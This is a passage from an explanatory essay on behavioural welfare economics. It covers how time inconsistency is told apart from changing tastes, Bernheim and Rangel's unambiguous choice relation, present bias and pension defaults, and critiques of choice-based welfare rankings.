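- in advance, if the sum of f(s) × u(x, s) over all states is greater than the sum of f(s) × u(y, s).

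In other words, she has one utility function, knows the true probabilities, and plans by averaging her utility across the possible states. The theorem assumes that the options lie along a line, such as the number of hours to work on Tuesday. It also assumes that in every state her preferences on the day are strict and *single-peaked*, meaning she has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Strict preferences over only two options are always single-peaked. Finally, the theorem assumes that the analyst knows her full advance ranking and every ranking she might have on the day.

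Under these assumptions, her choices are compatible with time consistency unless she ranks some pair of options one way in advance and *always* ranks them the other way on the day. If the analyst has seen only part of her advance ranking, he must also look for circles that combine her advance preferences with preferences she has on the day in every state, like the circle with the apple, the pear and the plum. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment of this type whose data contain either pattern.

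The case of two snacks shows why the theorem holds. Suppose she prefers the Snickers by 1 unit on a share p of days and the apple by b units on the rest. She orders the apple if (1 − p) × b is greater than p, or equivalently if b is greater than p/(1 − p). Her choices reveal which snack she prefers but not by how much, so the analyst can always suppose that b is large enough. It has to be above 4 if p is 0.8, and above 99 if p is 0.99. The theorem permits a preference for the apple more than 99 times as strong as the one for the Snickers, but that is hard to believe. The theorem is therefore about what we can prove from such data, and an analyst may still find one explanation much more plausible than another.

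When the options don't lie along a line, some subtler patterns of choice also rule out time consistency. For example, a person choosing between two lotteries with snacks as prizes might prefer one in advance but the other on the day, in every state. Strack and Taubinsky don't think this makes inconsistency much easier to detect in practice.

The same problem affects estimates of β, the present-bias factor. In one of their examples, a person plans to split a task equally between two dates. When the first date comes, she does 45% of the task on average, with a good deal of variation. These figures roughly match those from the Berkeley experiment on Greek letters and Tetris. If the difficulty of the work varies independently between the two dates and she learns both difficulties on the first, one reasonable cost function gives a β of 0.82. Other assumptions about what she learns and when, combined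 with slightly different cost functions, fit the same data exactly and give values from 0.15 to 8.17. A β above 1 would mean she gives the present too little weight.

If reversals came only from stable differences in how present-biased people are, the same people would reverse to the same degree each time. In the grocery study, people's tendency to switch to less healthy food at one delivery had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.33 with their tendency at another, so stable differences explain between 4% and 11% of the variation. In the Berkeley data, they explain at most 2%. Much of the rest could come from circumstances changing people's tastes between the two choices, though carelessness in choosing would also lower these figures.

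Strack and Taubinsky don't dismiss present bias. They doubt it is a coincidence that in most studies people switch towards whatever gratifies them sooner. We wouldn't expect this pattern from varying tastes alone. Varying tastes could explain it only if the rare days strongly favoured the healthy or diligent option in one domain after another.

A laboratory study points to causes of reversal other than temptation. In *Choice reversal without temptation*, Casari and Dragone (2015) asked people for a plan and tracked what they did over several dates. They found widespread reversals and a demand for flexibility. People who mainly feared giving in to temptation would want fewer options later, so the demand for flexibility fits better with people expecting to learn something.

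### Evidence of a true inconsistency

In the healthy-snack example, we could separate the two explanations by offering the person a state-contingent order before the day comes: the healthy snack if she feels overfull, and the unhealthy one otherwise. A time-consistent person would accept, because that is what she will choose anyway. A present-biased person who wants to eat well would ask for the healthy snack on ordinary days too, and then take the unhealthy one when an ordinary day arrives. Her choices conflict even though she is choosing for the same state both times. This test works only if she can describe the relevant states beforehand and someone can tell which one has come about.

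Strack and Taubinsky propose measuring how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose that in advance a person would give up $1 to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, she would give up $1 for the unhealthy snack 80% of the time and $5 for the healthy one 20% of the time. On average, then, the healthy snack is worth

0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20

more to her on the day. A time-consistent person would have offered 20 cents in advance, not a dollar. All the payments have to come at the same later date, so that impatience for money doesn't distort the comparison, and a dollar at that date must be worth the same to her whatever state she is in on the day. With small sums and a distant payment date, this is fairly plausible. In the version of the paper published in 2026, Strack and Taubinsky again conclude that researchers can identify inconsistency when preferences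 can be "priced out" in this way.

An experiment by Augenblick and Rabin comes close to meeting these conditions. Participants said how much work they would do for various amounts of money, paid later. If present bias is the only source of inconsistency, people should ask for 1/β times as much pay per extra unit of work when the work is due immediately as when it is due later. With a β of 0.8, that is 25% more. Random changes in how tedious the work feels cancel out when the researchers average over many decisions.

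Another possible sign of a real conflict is a willingness to restrict one's own future choices. A time-consistent person never gains by removing options, and she may lose if her tastes might change. In a 2021 draft, Strack and Taubinsky held that if someone takes up a commitment contract, which penalises or prevents a change of mind, this unambiguously rules out time consistency. By 2022 they were more cautious and noted that some people sign up by mistake. People with a self-control problem may also decline such a contract because they want to keep some flexibility.

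Even strong evidence of this kind would not show that the earlier choice was right. People can show the same pattern because they overestimate how fast they will work, or because they dislike the effort of resisting temptation. For example, a person might order the apple while the Snickers is out of sight, then take the Snickers when it is in front of her because resisting it would make her afternoon unpleasant.

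### When choosing itself matters

The delegation test assumes that people don't care about the act of choosing. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) examines what happens when they do. The man in the earlier example splits a cash prize to avoid guilt but would love somebody else to force the whole prize on him. Under the delegation test, his guilt at choosing is part of the frame, so a planner who follows his choices splits the prize and gives him the outcome he likes less.

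More choice data can't solve this. Let U(X, x) be his utility from taking option x from menu X. His choices from a menu show only that the option he takes has the highest U of those on that menu. If we add to U a function W(X) that depends only on the menu, the utility of every option on a menu changes by the same amount, so he chooses as before. His choices therefore fit any view about which menus are better for him. Offering him a choice between menus doesn't help, since he would feel guilty about that choice too. And no choice can reveal how a person would feel about having no choice at all.

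Bernheim and colleagues propose a remedy that combines choices with questions about feelings:

1. For each option in a set of choices, ask people what they feel, or expect to feel, if they take it.
2. Use their actual choices to estimate how much weight they give to each feeling.
3. Ask them what they feel when somebody else assigns the outcome, and apply the same weights.

The analyst infers from people's behaviour how much guilt they will put up with for an extra dollar, so he doesn't need them to say how happy they are overall.

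They tested this with 2,740 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants divided money with a stranger in seven games. In the first, they could take $2 and give the stranger 50 cents, or take $4 and give nothing. In the last, they could take $2 and give $2, or take $2.50 and give nothing. The share choosing the more equal split rose from 32% in the first game to 83% in the last. In other rounds, a computer assigned the same splits. After each outcome, participants rated their guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, sense of fairness, sense of unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction on a five-point scale.

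By this measure, people were better off with a given split when the computer had assigned it than when they had chosen it themselves. The difference was larger for the unequal splits. An analyst who looked only at choices would therefore overestimate how much people gain from being assigned the more equal split, and could conclude that they prefer it when they prefer the other. People were also worse off if they merely knew that an option that paid more had existed. Their ratings of happiness and satisfaction didn't capture everything that mattered to them, since other feelings, such as guilt, helped predict their choices even after accounting for those ratings.

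Some participants could also leave a game for a fixed payment, without the stranger ever learning that there had been anything to share. Many left even when they could have made more by staying and giving nothing. Economists have used such decisions to put a price on the discomfort of being asked to share. But that price does not measure how much better off people would be if nobody had asked them, because having both options made each one less attractive.

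The remedy works only if people care only about their own mental states, the list of feelings is complete enough, and each feeling counts as much when somebody else decides as when people choose for themselves. Bernheim and colleagues found that the weights held up when they moved from the sharing games to the games with an exit. They can't check this directly for outcomes the computer assigned, because nobody made a choice in those cases. Also, the stakes were only a few dollars, and sharing with a stranger probably arouses more guilt than most purchases do.

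In additional surveys, however, people said that unpleasant emotions led them to avoid spending time on important decisions about money, health and careers. They also expected to benefit from measures to improve their own behaviour, such as higher penalties for withdrawing retirement savings early, if the measures were voluntary. So a person who would choose such a penalty for herself might benefit less from it if the government imposed it.

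### Questions to ask of a reversal

Suppose Norman orders a salad at 1 pm, when he has just eaten, and in another week orders a sandwich at 4 pm, when he is hungry. To find out whether the two orders really conflict, an analyst can ask the following questions in order.

1. Would he get the same thing in the same state? If one meeting takes place before his usual lunch and the other just after it, he may simply want more food when he is hungry. To keep the example going, suppose he will be equally hungry at both.
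2. Would the remaining difference matter if somebody else ordered for him? His hunger at the time of ordering would not change what either meal is like a week later, so it is a frame.
3. Did he know more on one occasion? He might have heard in between that the caterer's salads are awful, and then the later order is simply better informed. If he has learned nothing of the kind, both orders rest on the same information, because he places each a week ahead. This question becomes harder if he changes his order at the table, since by then he knows how he feels, and the analyst would want to know what he would have ordered in advance for a day like this one.
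4. Does ordering matter to him in itself? Norman may be proud of having ordered a salad in front of his colleagues. The planner can't give him that pride by ordering it for him, so the order may say little about which lunch would be better for him. The analyst can ask Norman about this, or compare how he feels about a lunch he ordered and the same lunch when it simply arrives.

If Norman feels nothing in particular about ordering, the conflict is real. He asked for two different lunches for the same state, with the same information, and the only difference is how hungry he was when he ordered.

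## Counting only the choices that are never contradicted

Norman's two lunch orders conflict, and an analyst can't tell from the orders which one to follow. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that the analyst rank one option above another only where all of a person's choices agree, and leave the remaining pairs unranked. If Norman never orders liver when he could have the salad or the sandwich, both rank above liver, but neither ranks above the other.

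### The unambiguous choice relation

The analyst starts with a set of options, which can be anything from snacks to lifetime spending plans. A *constraint set*, or menu, contains the options open to a person on some occasion, given the information she has. Each choice situation pairs a menu with a frame. The *choice correspondence* lists what she would be willing to take in each situation, which is usually one option but may be several if she doesn't mind which she gets. The analyst doesn't need to observe every choice, since he can predict some of them from a model of her behaviour, and he doesn't need a theory of why she chooses as she does.

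He then decides which of her choices belong in the welfare-relevant domain. He may exclude those she made under a misunderstanding, for instance, or include them all. Within that domain, x ranks above y if she never chooses y when x is on the menu, whatever the other options and the frame. Bernheim and Rangel call this the *unambiguous choice relation* and write it x P* y.

If both of Norah's choices count, neither snack ranks above the other. According to Ferreira, the approach leaves open which snack is better for her.

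### Why the ranking never runs in a circle

Suppose the same person, who picks an apple over a pear, a pear over a plum, and a plum over an apple, takes the apple when offered all three. This is Bernheim and Rangel's example with fruit in place of letters. She never takes a pear when an apple is available, so the apple ranks above the pear. She never takes a plum when a pear is available, so the pear ranks above the plum. But she takes the plum when offered only a plum and an apple, and the apple when offered all three, so the apple and the plum remain unranked.

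P* is therefore not transitive, since the apple ranks above the pear and the pear above the plum, but the apple doesn't rank above the plum. P* still can't contain a circle of options in which each ranks above the next and the last ranks above the first. If it did, she couldn't choose anything from a menu of just those options, because she never takes an option when one that ranks above it is available. That contradicts the assumption that she has to choose something from every menu.

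The proof assumes that every finite menu appears in the domain and that she chooses something from each (which can be "none of these", if that is an option). If the analyst knows only her choices from the three pairs, the first assumption fails and P* forms a cycle. Each fruit then ranks below another, so he can't say which is best for her. The problem disappears once he knows what she would take from the full bowl. In practice he will often have to predict that, so he still needs a good model of her behaviour, even if he can do without a theory of her welfare.

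Bernheim and Rangel also prove a slightly stronger result, using a weaker relation for "at least as good as". On this relation, x is at least as good as y if, whenever both are on the menu and the person is willing to choose y, she is also willing to choose x. Suppose a planner moves her through a series of options, each at least as good as the one before, and at least one step is an improvement under P*. Then the first option can't be at least as good as the last. So nobody can lead the planner round in a circle of such steps and charge him a little for each one.

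An option is a *weak individual welfare optimum* on a menu if nothing else there ranks above it. In the full bowl, only the apple qualifies. When there is just an apple and a plum, both do, even though she would always take the plum. Bernheim and Rangel defend counting both with an example loosely based on an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper. A shopper buys strawberry jam whenever the shop has one other flavour, and buys nothing when it has thirty. Faced with thirty flavours, she might be best off with nothing, because that is what she chooses, or with strawberry, because she picks it whenever the decision is simple enough not to overwhelm her. Her choices alone don't settle which is better for her, so both options count as optima.

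### Why no other ranking does better

One could build many other rankings from the same choices. Bernheim and Rangel are interested in those that never overrule a choice, meaning that if a person would take y from a menu in at least one frame in the domain, nothing else on that menu ranks above y. A ranking that leaves every pair unranked meets this condition, but it is useless.

P* is the most discerning of the rankings that never overrule a person's choices, meaning that it includes every comparison found in any of the others. A ranking that places x above y overrules her choice if she ever takes y when x is available. So a ranking that overrules nothing can place x above y only if she never does this, and in that case P* also places x above y.

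In his 2016 paper, Bernheim reaches the same relation from three requirements:

1. The ranking has no circles.
2. If she never chooses y when x is available, x ranks above y.
3. If she chooses x from a menu in some situation within the domain, nothing on that menu ranks above x.

Only P* satisfies all three requirements, because the second requires the analyst to accept every comparison in P* and the third rules out adding any others.

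The third is the most open to question. Bernheim defends it by arguing that the analyst already removed every choice he could identify as a mistake when he settled on the domain, so if he still wants to call some choice a mistake, he should have removed it then. But an analyst can have good reason to suspect a mistake without being sure. If he thinks Norah's choice of the Snickers was probably a lapse, he must either exclude it altogether or give it the same standing as her order for the apple.

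The third requirement implies that no policy can improve on a choice that counts. Bernheim and Rangel extend this to whole economies. If every choice counts, firms maximise profits and the standard market failures are absent, then a competitive market reaches an outcome to which no feasible alternative is better for everyone at once under P*. This holds however erratically consumers behave. The result supports markets less strongly than it appears to, because it mostly reflects how few improvements an analyst can identify under P* when people's choices conflict.

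### A separate self for every frame

Economists already dealt with conflicting choices by treating one person as several selves. Norah's planning self wants the apple and her eating self wants the Snickers. An outcome is better for her if every self prefers it. Economists normally apply this test, the Pareto criterion, to groups of people, and they call it *multi-self Pareto* when they apply it within one person.

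It gives exactly the same ranking as P* if every menu can come up in every frame and her choices within each frame follow a single utility function. If all her selves prefer x to y, none of them takes y when x is available. If even one self likes y at least as much as x, that self would be willing to take y when offered the two, so x does not rank above y.

Anchoring meets both conditions. In experiments by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, drawing people's attention to a number changed how much they would pay for things, but their choices were consistent for any given number. An analyst can treat each number as a frame, imagine a separate self choosing in each frame, and ask what all the selves agree on. Bernheim and Rangel see an advantage in deriving these selves from choices, because the analyst doesn't have to believe that the brain actually contains several decision-makers.

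Present bias doesn't meet the first condition, since nobody can decide in period 3 what to consume in period 1. Economists who use the multi-self criterion for present bias usually assume instead that each self cares only about the present and the future. This has the absurd consequence that consuming everything in the final period always counts as an optimum, even if β is 1 and the person has no present bias, because the final self would object to any change. P* avoids this problem, and as β approaches 1, its ranking approaches the one an economist would normally use for a consistent person.

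### Present-biased choosers

Bernheim and Rangel work out exactly when one plan ranks above another for people with present bias. The frame here is the timetable of decisions, meaning what the person can decide in each period and what she can commit to in advance. They count choices made under every conceivable timetable, assume that she correctly foresees what she will do later, and set the utility of consuming nothing to 0.

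Let C be a plan that gives her utility u₁ in period 1, u₂ in period 2 and so on, and let C′ be another plan with utilities u′₁, u′₂ and so on. Then C ranks above C′ if and only if

u₁ + βδ × u₂ + (βδ)² × u₃ + … > u′₁ + β × [δ × u′₂ + δ² × u′₃ + …]

The right-hand side is how much she values C′ in period 1. On the left-hand side, β applies again for every further period of delay, which makes the test much harder for C to pass.

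In the earlier example, A yields 10 in period 3, B yields 8 in period 2, β is 0.7 and δ is 1.

| Option | Discounted by βδ every period | First-period utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 × 0.7 × 10 = 4.9 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| B | 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 | 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 |

A would rank above B only if 4.9 exceeded 5.6, and B would rank above A only if 5.6 exceeded 7, so neither ranks above the other. If we vary what B yields, A ranks above it only if B yields less than 7, and B ranks above A only if B yields more than 10. Her choices give the same thresholds. When B yields less than 7, she takes A whether she decides in period 1 or period 2, and when B yields more than 10, she takes B both times.

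With longer delays she can end up much further from what she would have planned. Suppose she can have 10 in period 4, or stop early for 7.1 in period 3, 5 in period 2 or 3.6 in period 1, and can't commit in advance. In period 3 she would take the 7.1, because 10 a period later is worth only 7 to her. She foresees this, so in period 2 she would compare 5 now with 0.7 × 7.1 = 4.97 and take the 5. She foresees that too, so in period 1 she compares 3.6 now with 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 and takes the 3.6. Had she been able to commit in period 1, she would have chosen the 10, then worth 7 to her. Since she takes the 3.6 under one timetable and the 10 under another, neither ranks above the other. Arrangements like this can lead her to take any immediate reward above 0.7³ × 10 = 3.43, which is why β appears once for every period of delay.

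P* can even fail to rank a larger reward above a smaller one on the same date. The formula gives 4.9 for a reward of 10 in period 3, while the first-period utility of 8 in period 3 is 5.6. In a straight choice she would take the 10. But suppose she can commit in period 1 to the 8, and can get the 10 only by waiting through period 2, when 7.1 will be on offer. She knows she would take the 7.1, which is worth 4.97 to her in period 1, so she commits to the 8. She has therefore chosen 8 when 10 was available. Under P*, that single choice leaves the two rewards unranked, even though most people would say she made it only to protect herself from temptation.

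This makes the criterion nearly useless over long horizons. Suppose each period is a day, β is 0.95 and δ is 1, which is a mild present bias. Utility 30 days away then has a weight of 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21, on the left-hand side of the test and 0.95 on the right, so a reward 30 days away must be more than four times as large as another on the same day to rank above it. For rewards a year away, the left-hand weight is less than one hundred-millionth. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that with short periods the criterion may be informative about short-term procrastination but not about retirement. The result also depends on how long "now" lasts. With monthly periods and the same β, a reward a year away would have a left-hand weight of 0.54.

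If a plan C ranks above another plan C′, she would also choose C over C′ in period 1, because the left-hand side can never exceed her first-period valuation of C. The reverse doesn't hold, as A and B show. An analyst could rank more pairs of plans by excluding decisions made in stages, but he would need a reason to trust those decisions less than commitments.

### What an object is worth when the answer varies

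With shorter horizons or simpler frames, P* often gives a range where standard economics gives a single number. In Bernheim's simplest case, the amount a person will accept for an object varies between $3 and $5 depending on the frame. The analyst concludes that owning the object is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her, without trying to find out which amount is right.

The same method works for policies. Suppose a resident would pay up to $90 for a year's use of a new swimming pool if she decided in July, but only up to $40 if she decided in January. She would get the same pool either way, so the month is a frame. If the pool costs her $30 in taxes, she is better off with it, because she would choose that deal in either month. At $100 she is worse off, because she would refuse it in either month. At $60 she would accept in July and refuse in January, so the analyst can't tell whether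 she is better off.

In general, suppose she chooses in frame d as if she were maximising y + U(x, d), where y is money and x is everything else. For a policy that changes x from x₀ to x₁ and leaves her money unchanged, the analyst calculates U(x₁, d) − U(x₀, d) in every frame that counts. The range runs from the smallest of these differences to the largest. If he finds good reason to exclude some frames, the range narrows or stays the same.

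Bernheim and Rangel prove that as a person's inconsistencies become smaller, the range shrinks towards the figure that standard economics would give. If she would pay $64 in January and $66 in July, an economist who ignored the difference would make at most a small error. This result supports the common practice of ignoring minor inconsistencies, but it doesn't help with the Amsterdam office workers, because most of those who first picked fruit later reversed their choice outright.

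When a policy changes only the frame and not people's options, the range always includes zero. For example, an advertisement that encourages people to save might change how much they save without changing their options. If their choices with and without the advertisement both count, the analyst can't say whether it makes them better or worse off. To judge it, the analyst has to find grounds for discounting some of those choices.

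### Default contributions to pensions

Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) applied this approach to American workplace pensions in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*. Employees with a 401(k) plan choose what share of their pay to contribute, and those who do nothing contribute at a default rate. Earlier studies had found that changing the default, for example from 0% to 3%, had a powerful effect on contributions, especially compared with the effect of taxes on capital income.

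Economists disagree about why employees stick with the default. Employees may put off the paperwork because of present bias, pay no attention, or take the default as a suggestion of how much to save. Each theory implies that they would choose differently in some other frame. If present bias is the cause, for instance, they might readily commit today to filling in the form tomorrow.

Workers act as if opting out of the default were extremely costly in the usual frame, but would act as if it cost very little in most of the alternative frames. Bernheim reports that the analyst's conclusions nevertheless varied surprisingly little with which frames count. The analyst subtracts the cost of opting out only for workers who opt out, and their apparent cost is much lower than that of workers who stay with the default.

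Suppose that, of 100 workers, 80 act as if opting out would cost them $2,000 and stay with the default, while 20 act as if it would cost them $100 and opt out. The average apparent cost is $1,620. But only the 20 who opt out incur any cost, a total of $2,000, or $20 per worker. If the analyst decides that this cost isn't real and ignores it, his estimate of welfare changes by $20 per worker, not $1,620.

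This result shows that conflicting choices don't always lead to conflicting conclusions about policy. How far it applies to other cases is less certain. In models with realistic parameters, Bernheim and colleagues found that the best default, the size of the welfare effects and the amount of ambiguity all depended on the theory of behaviour, on which choices counted and on other features of the plan. The result is consistent with Bernheim and Rangel's warning about retirement, because the pension study considers particular frames for one decision, whereas their theorem for present bias covers every possible timetable of decisions over a lifetime.

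### More choices, fewer rankings

Strangely, an analyst using P* can only lose rankings as he observes more choices. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, object that P* is usually coarse to begin with and becomes coarser as the data grow. If the resident decides about the pool again during a heatwave and would now pay $120, the range widens from $40–$90 to $40–$120, and no further decision can narrow it.

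How often a person makes each choice makes no difference either. If Norman orders the salad over the sandwich 999 times and the sandwich over the salad once, the two are unranked, just as they would be if he had ordered each 500 times. One careless tick on an order form can therefore remove a ranking supported by years of consistent choices, unless the analyst can show that the tick was careless.

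Bernheim replies that admitting ambiguity is honest where choices conflict, because it reflects the limits of what we know. An analyst who wants a sharper answer should look for evidence about which choices deserve to count. Bernheim and Rangel add that behavioural theories generally describe people whose choices are largely coherent, so analysts should still be able to rank plenty of pairs of options. They concede, however, that choice might become essentially useless as a guide if an analyst combined every known inconsistency in one domain.

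The reply is reasonable, but it means that the analyst has to do most of his analysis before he applies P*. Adding evidence about what people choose can never refine the ranking, so he can refine it only by excluding some of their choices. If he finds no grounds for excluding any, he has to accept the widest range the data produce.

One alternative is to look for the ranking that best fits a person's choices. Rubinstein and Salant mention an index by Apesteguia and Ballester that measures how far a set of choices is from maximising a given ranking. The ranking with the smallest distance then counts as her welfare ranking. With this method, 999 salads can outweigh one sandwich. It doesn't help with Norah, who chose each snack once, because either ranking leaves one of her choices unexplained. It also relies on people's errors being less common than their sound choices. The Amsterdam workers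 mostly chose fruit or sweets depending on when they were asked, so counting their choices would mainly show how often they were asked in advance.

### Mistakes that nothing contradicts

P* can also go wrong when a person's choices all agree. If she makes the same mistake every time, no choice contradicts it, and the analyst will count the mistaken option as better for her.

Bernheim considers an economist who sees that Norman never orders salad and suggests that he really prefers it but orders other food out of habit. If Norman wouldn't order a salad in any setting, Bernheim isn't prepared to accept that Norman would be better off with one by his own judgment. The economist may have made up a preference that no choice could ever reveal.

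Bernheim expects that somebody can design a setting free of any real distortion. For example, people tend to pick candidates who appear near the top of a ballot, so if an analyst looked only at long lists, every choice might be distorted. But the analyst could offer the candidates in pairs, or place two names diagonally on a screen and adjust their positions until neither has an advantage. If people then choose differently, those choices provide the needed contradiction of the ones made from long lists.

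This is a good answer to an economist who invents hidden preferences, but it doesn't fully protect against hidden mistakes. Bernheim's argument concerns Norman's choices in every possible setting, but an analyst has seen him in only a few. If Norman avoids salad because he once got food poisoning and overestimates the risk, his orders will look consistent until somebody thinks to correct his belief and offer him salad again.

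Rubinstein and Salant go further and construct a case in which an option that always comes out ahead is the worse one. Someone ranks four lunches on two occasions:

- curry, burger, salad, pie
- pie, burger, salad, curry.

The burger ranks above the salad in both reports, so it also does under P*. Now suppose that whenever she reports two dishes in the wrong order, she also reverses the order of all the dishes between them in her true ranking. The first report can't be her true ranking, because the second swaps the curry and the pie without reversing the burger and the salad between them. The second can't be her true ranking for the same reason. Only two rankings fit both reports: curry, salad, burger, pie; and pie, salad, burger, curry. Both place the salad above the burger, contrary to P*.

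The example proves that unanimous choices needn't reflect what is better for a person, but it doesn't show that this happens often. It depends entirely on the assumption that large mistakes are accompanied by smaller ones, which Rubinstein and Salant present as an observer's conjecture, without supporting data.

### Modelling the mistake

Rubinstein and Salant think an analyst should assume that the person has one true ranking, conjecture a process that distorts it, and work out which true rankings could have produced the observed behaviour. If none could have, the analyst has refuted the conjecture and must try another.

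One of their examples concerns a person who looks at options a, b and c in alphabetical order. On Mondays she takes c if she can, and otherwise a. On Fridays she takes a if she can, and otherwise c. P* ranks both a and c above b, but doesn't rank them against each other. Suppose she is *satisficing*, meaning she takes the first option that is good enough, or the best one if none is. On Mondays she passes over a and takes c, so a was not good enough that day, and c must be better than a. On Fridays her standards are lower, so she stops at a, the first option she sees. Her true ranking is therefore c, a, b. The analyst has used information about how she searches to resolve a conflict that P* leaves open.

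Small errors can be informative too. Someone ranks three political parties once as Left, Centre, Right and once as Centre, Right, Left. If she only confuses parties that are next to each other in her true ranking, that ranking must be Centre, Left, Right. Swapping the first two parties gives the first report, and swapping the last two gives the second. Under P*, the analyst could say only that she prefers the Centre to the Right.

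Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, also argue for using a model of how people choose over a "model-less" approach, while discussing some problems with it. The obvious difficulty is finding the right model. If the Monday and Friday shopper just finds *a* more appealing at the end of the week, the satisficing model fits her behaviour perfectly but gives her a true ranking she doesn't have. Bernheim complains that behavioural theories are easy to adjust when they fail, so several often survive for the same behaviour, as with the pension defaults. An analyst who picks one gets a precise answer, but perhaps only because he ignored the others.

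Rubinstein and Salant's method allows for some of this uncertainty. When the data leave several conjectures unrefuted, the analyst keeps every ranking consistent with at least one of them. Work by Green and Hojman suggests how he could then judge which outcome is better. They treat a person's choices as a compromise between several conflicting rankings, find all the rankings that could lie behind those choices, and count x as better than y only if every one of those rankings places x above y. This again applies the Pareto rule, but to possible explanations of the person's choices rather than to the choices themselves. Bernheim and Rangel object that this method doesn't always give the standard answer when a person is perfectly consistent, since even consistent choices could be a compromise between rankings that disagree.

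## Siding with the advance, calm or well-informed choice

An analyst who finds P* too coarse has to exclude some of a person's choices from the welfare-relevant domain and justify excluding those rather than others. Economists have usually argued that the person chose too soon before the reward, acted on a craving or some other urge, or misunderstood the options. The first argument would decide Norah's case in favour of the apple.

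### The long-run criterion

Under the *long-run criterion*, an analyst judges a person's welfare by her discounted utility with the present-bias factor β removed. In the earlier example, this makes A's 10 in period 3 worth more than B's 8 in period 2, so the analyst overrules her choice of B. He gets the same answer by asking what she would commit to in period 1. Bernheim points out that using the criterion amounts to counting commitments made at the earliest possible date and ignoring choices that conflict with them. Carroll and colleagues used the criterion in a study of pension defaults.

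The usual argument for trusting the earlier choice is that someone deciding in advance is removed from the experience, so nothing triggers the psychological processes behind lapses of self-control. The opposite argument is that people over-intellectualise when they plan ahead. Bernheim and Rangel don't think choice patterns alone can settle which argument is right.

Bernheim shows why by giving the same formula several interpretations. In one of them, the person's true utility shrinks by the same factor, 0.7, with every period of delay. Judged in period 1, A is worth 0.7 × 0.7 × 10 = 4.9 and B is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, so B is better. She picks A in period 1 only because an irrational anxiety about the distant future leads her to give period 3 as much weight as period 2. In period 2 she compares 8 with 7 and correctly takes B. On this interpretation she has a "future bias", and her mistake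 is the advance choice. She behaves like the present-biased person in every situation, so no amount of choice data can tell the two apart.

In another version, a planner who cares about every period bargains with a doer who cares only about the current one, and β is the planner's bargaining weight. In period 2 the planner values A at 10 and B at 8, while the doer values A at 0 and B at 8. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A scores 7 and B scores 8, as before. Bernheim remarks that the planner and the doer could equally be spouses. If they were, an analyst who used the long-run criterion would be taking one spouse's side.

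Brain scans don't obviously help settle which choice should count. Researchers have found that immediate and delayed payoffs activate different regions, but they can't tell from the scans which activity is the distortion. Activity in the first region could reflect temptation, and activity in the second could reflect excessive worry about the future.

Bernheim also appeals to ordinary experience. Many cultures value living in the moment, and people looking back on their lives tend to regret having worked too hard and spent too little time with their families. He wonders whether economists who recommend the long-run criterion for everyone are successful workaholics who think other people should be more like them. Removing β only strengthens the case for staying late at the office to get a promotion. I would not put much weight on the regret itself, because elsewhere in the paper Bernheim refuses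 to identify mistakes by regret, which he says arbitrarily favours the view after the event. But the example does show that people who look at their lives from a distance don't always favour the patient choice.

Bernheim and Rangel found a way to reach nearly the same answer as the long-run criterion without calling β a mistake. They start from the multi-self Pareto criterion, with one self for each period, and allow for the fact that choices never reveal how a later self feels about earlier consumption. Suppose the analyst accepts a lifetime spending plan only if, whatever the later selves feel about the past, no affordable alternative would be better for all the selves. Bernheim reports that, in the standard case of dividing a budget over time, the only plan that passes is the one the person would choose in the first period. If that period is short, this plan is almost the same as the one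 the long-run criterion recommends. However, the first self's choice is selected largely because she has no earlier consumption for the analyst to guess her feelings about. This is a limit of choice data, not a reason to think that she judges better than the later selves.

### Hot and cold modes

Bernheim agrees with defenders of the long-run criterion that addiction is a problem, and he and Rangel published a model of it in 2004. In their model, the addict has a single, stable set of preferences but two modes of choosing. In the *cold* mode, she takes the option she ranks highest. Cues associated with the drug can trigger the *hot* mode, in which she takes the drug whatever her preferences are.

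Bernheim and Rangel's reason for disregarding hot choices comes from neuroscience. A dopamine system measures how strongly cues in the environment are correlated with later rewards. According to the research they cite, addictive substances make this system malfunction so that it exaggerates the correlation. A former smoker who lights up at the sight of an ashtray is therefore acting on a false forecast of what the cigarette will do for her. Bernheim and Rangel exclude her choice because the forecast is false, and would not exclude it merely because she was agitated or close to the reward.

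This is why Bernheim doesn't extend the conclusion to impatience in general. He regards substance addiction as a distinctive neurobiological phenomenon, so evidence about it doesn't apply to an office worker who takes a Snickers or an employee who puts off filling in a pension form. An analyst who wants to discount those choices needs separate evidence that the person's forecast was wrong.

### Whether a calm person can judge need

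In the addiction model, a choice made in a hot state is no evidence of what the person prefers. Hunger, pain and exhaustion are different, because food, relief and rest are worth more to someone who needs them. A person who decides while she is comfortable may not realize how much more they will be worth to her when she needs them.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, describe an experiment in which Giordano and colleagues measured how much long-time heroin addicts would pay for a future dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. The experiment used real money and real drugs. Participants who were satiated when they answered offered significantly less than those who were deprived, although both groups were valuing a dose for the same familiar situation. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that even experienced addicts underestimate a craving they don't currently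 feel. Loewenstein, one of the researchers, has called such failures an *empathy gap*.

If that is right, people should not limit their future pain relief while they are calm. Suppose a patient who feels fine on Monday has to decide how much painkiller she may have after an operation on Thursday. She would probably allow herself too little, and an analyst who trusted her calm decision would make the same mistake.

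Krügel and Uhl offer another explanation, which they call a *sympathy gap*. The calm person may know what she will want later and disapprove of it. In the smoking experiment by Sayette and colleagues, people who first answered without a craving asked for less money to wait than the others, but they were not significantly worse at predicting how strong their later urge would be. This suggests they understood the craving and refused to give it much weight, although a failure to find a difference doesn't prove there was none.

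Krügel and Uhl also doubt that people could keep making the same forecasting error in recurring situations. Someone who orders a salad after lunch for the next day, then wishes at the table that she had ordered meat, would have to forget her disappointment every time. In their experiment on getting up early, they found that rested and tired selves disagreed about the value of sleep in the early morning. They argue that time alone can't explain the disagreement, and they know of no other study that has tried to separate the effect of time from that of a person's state.

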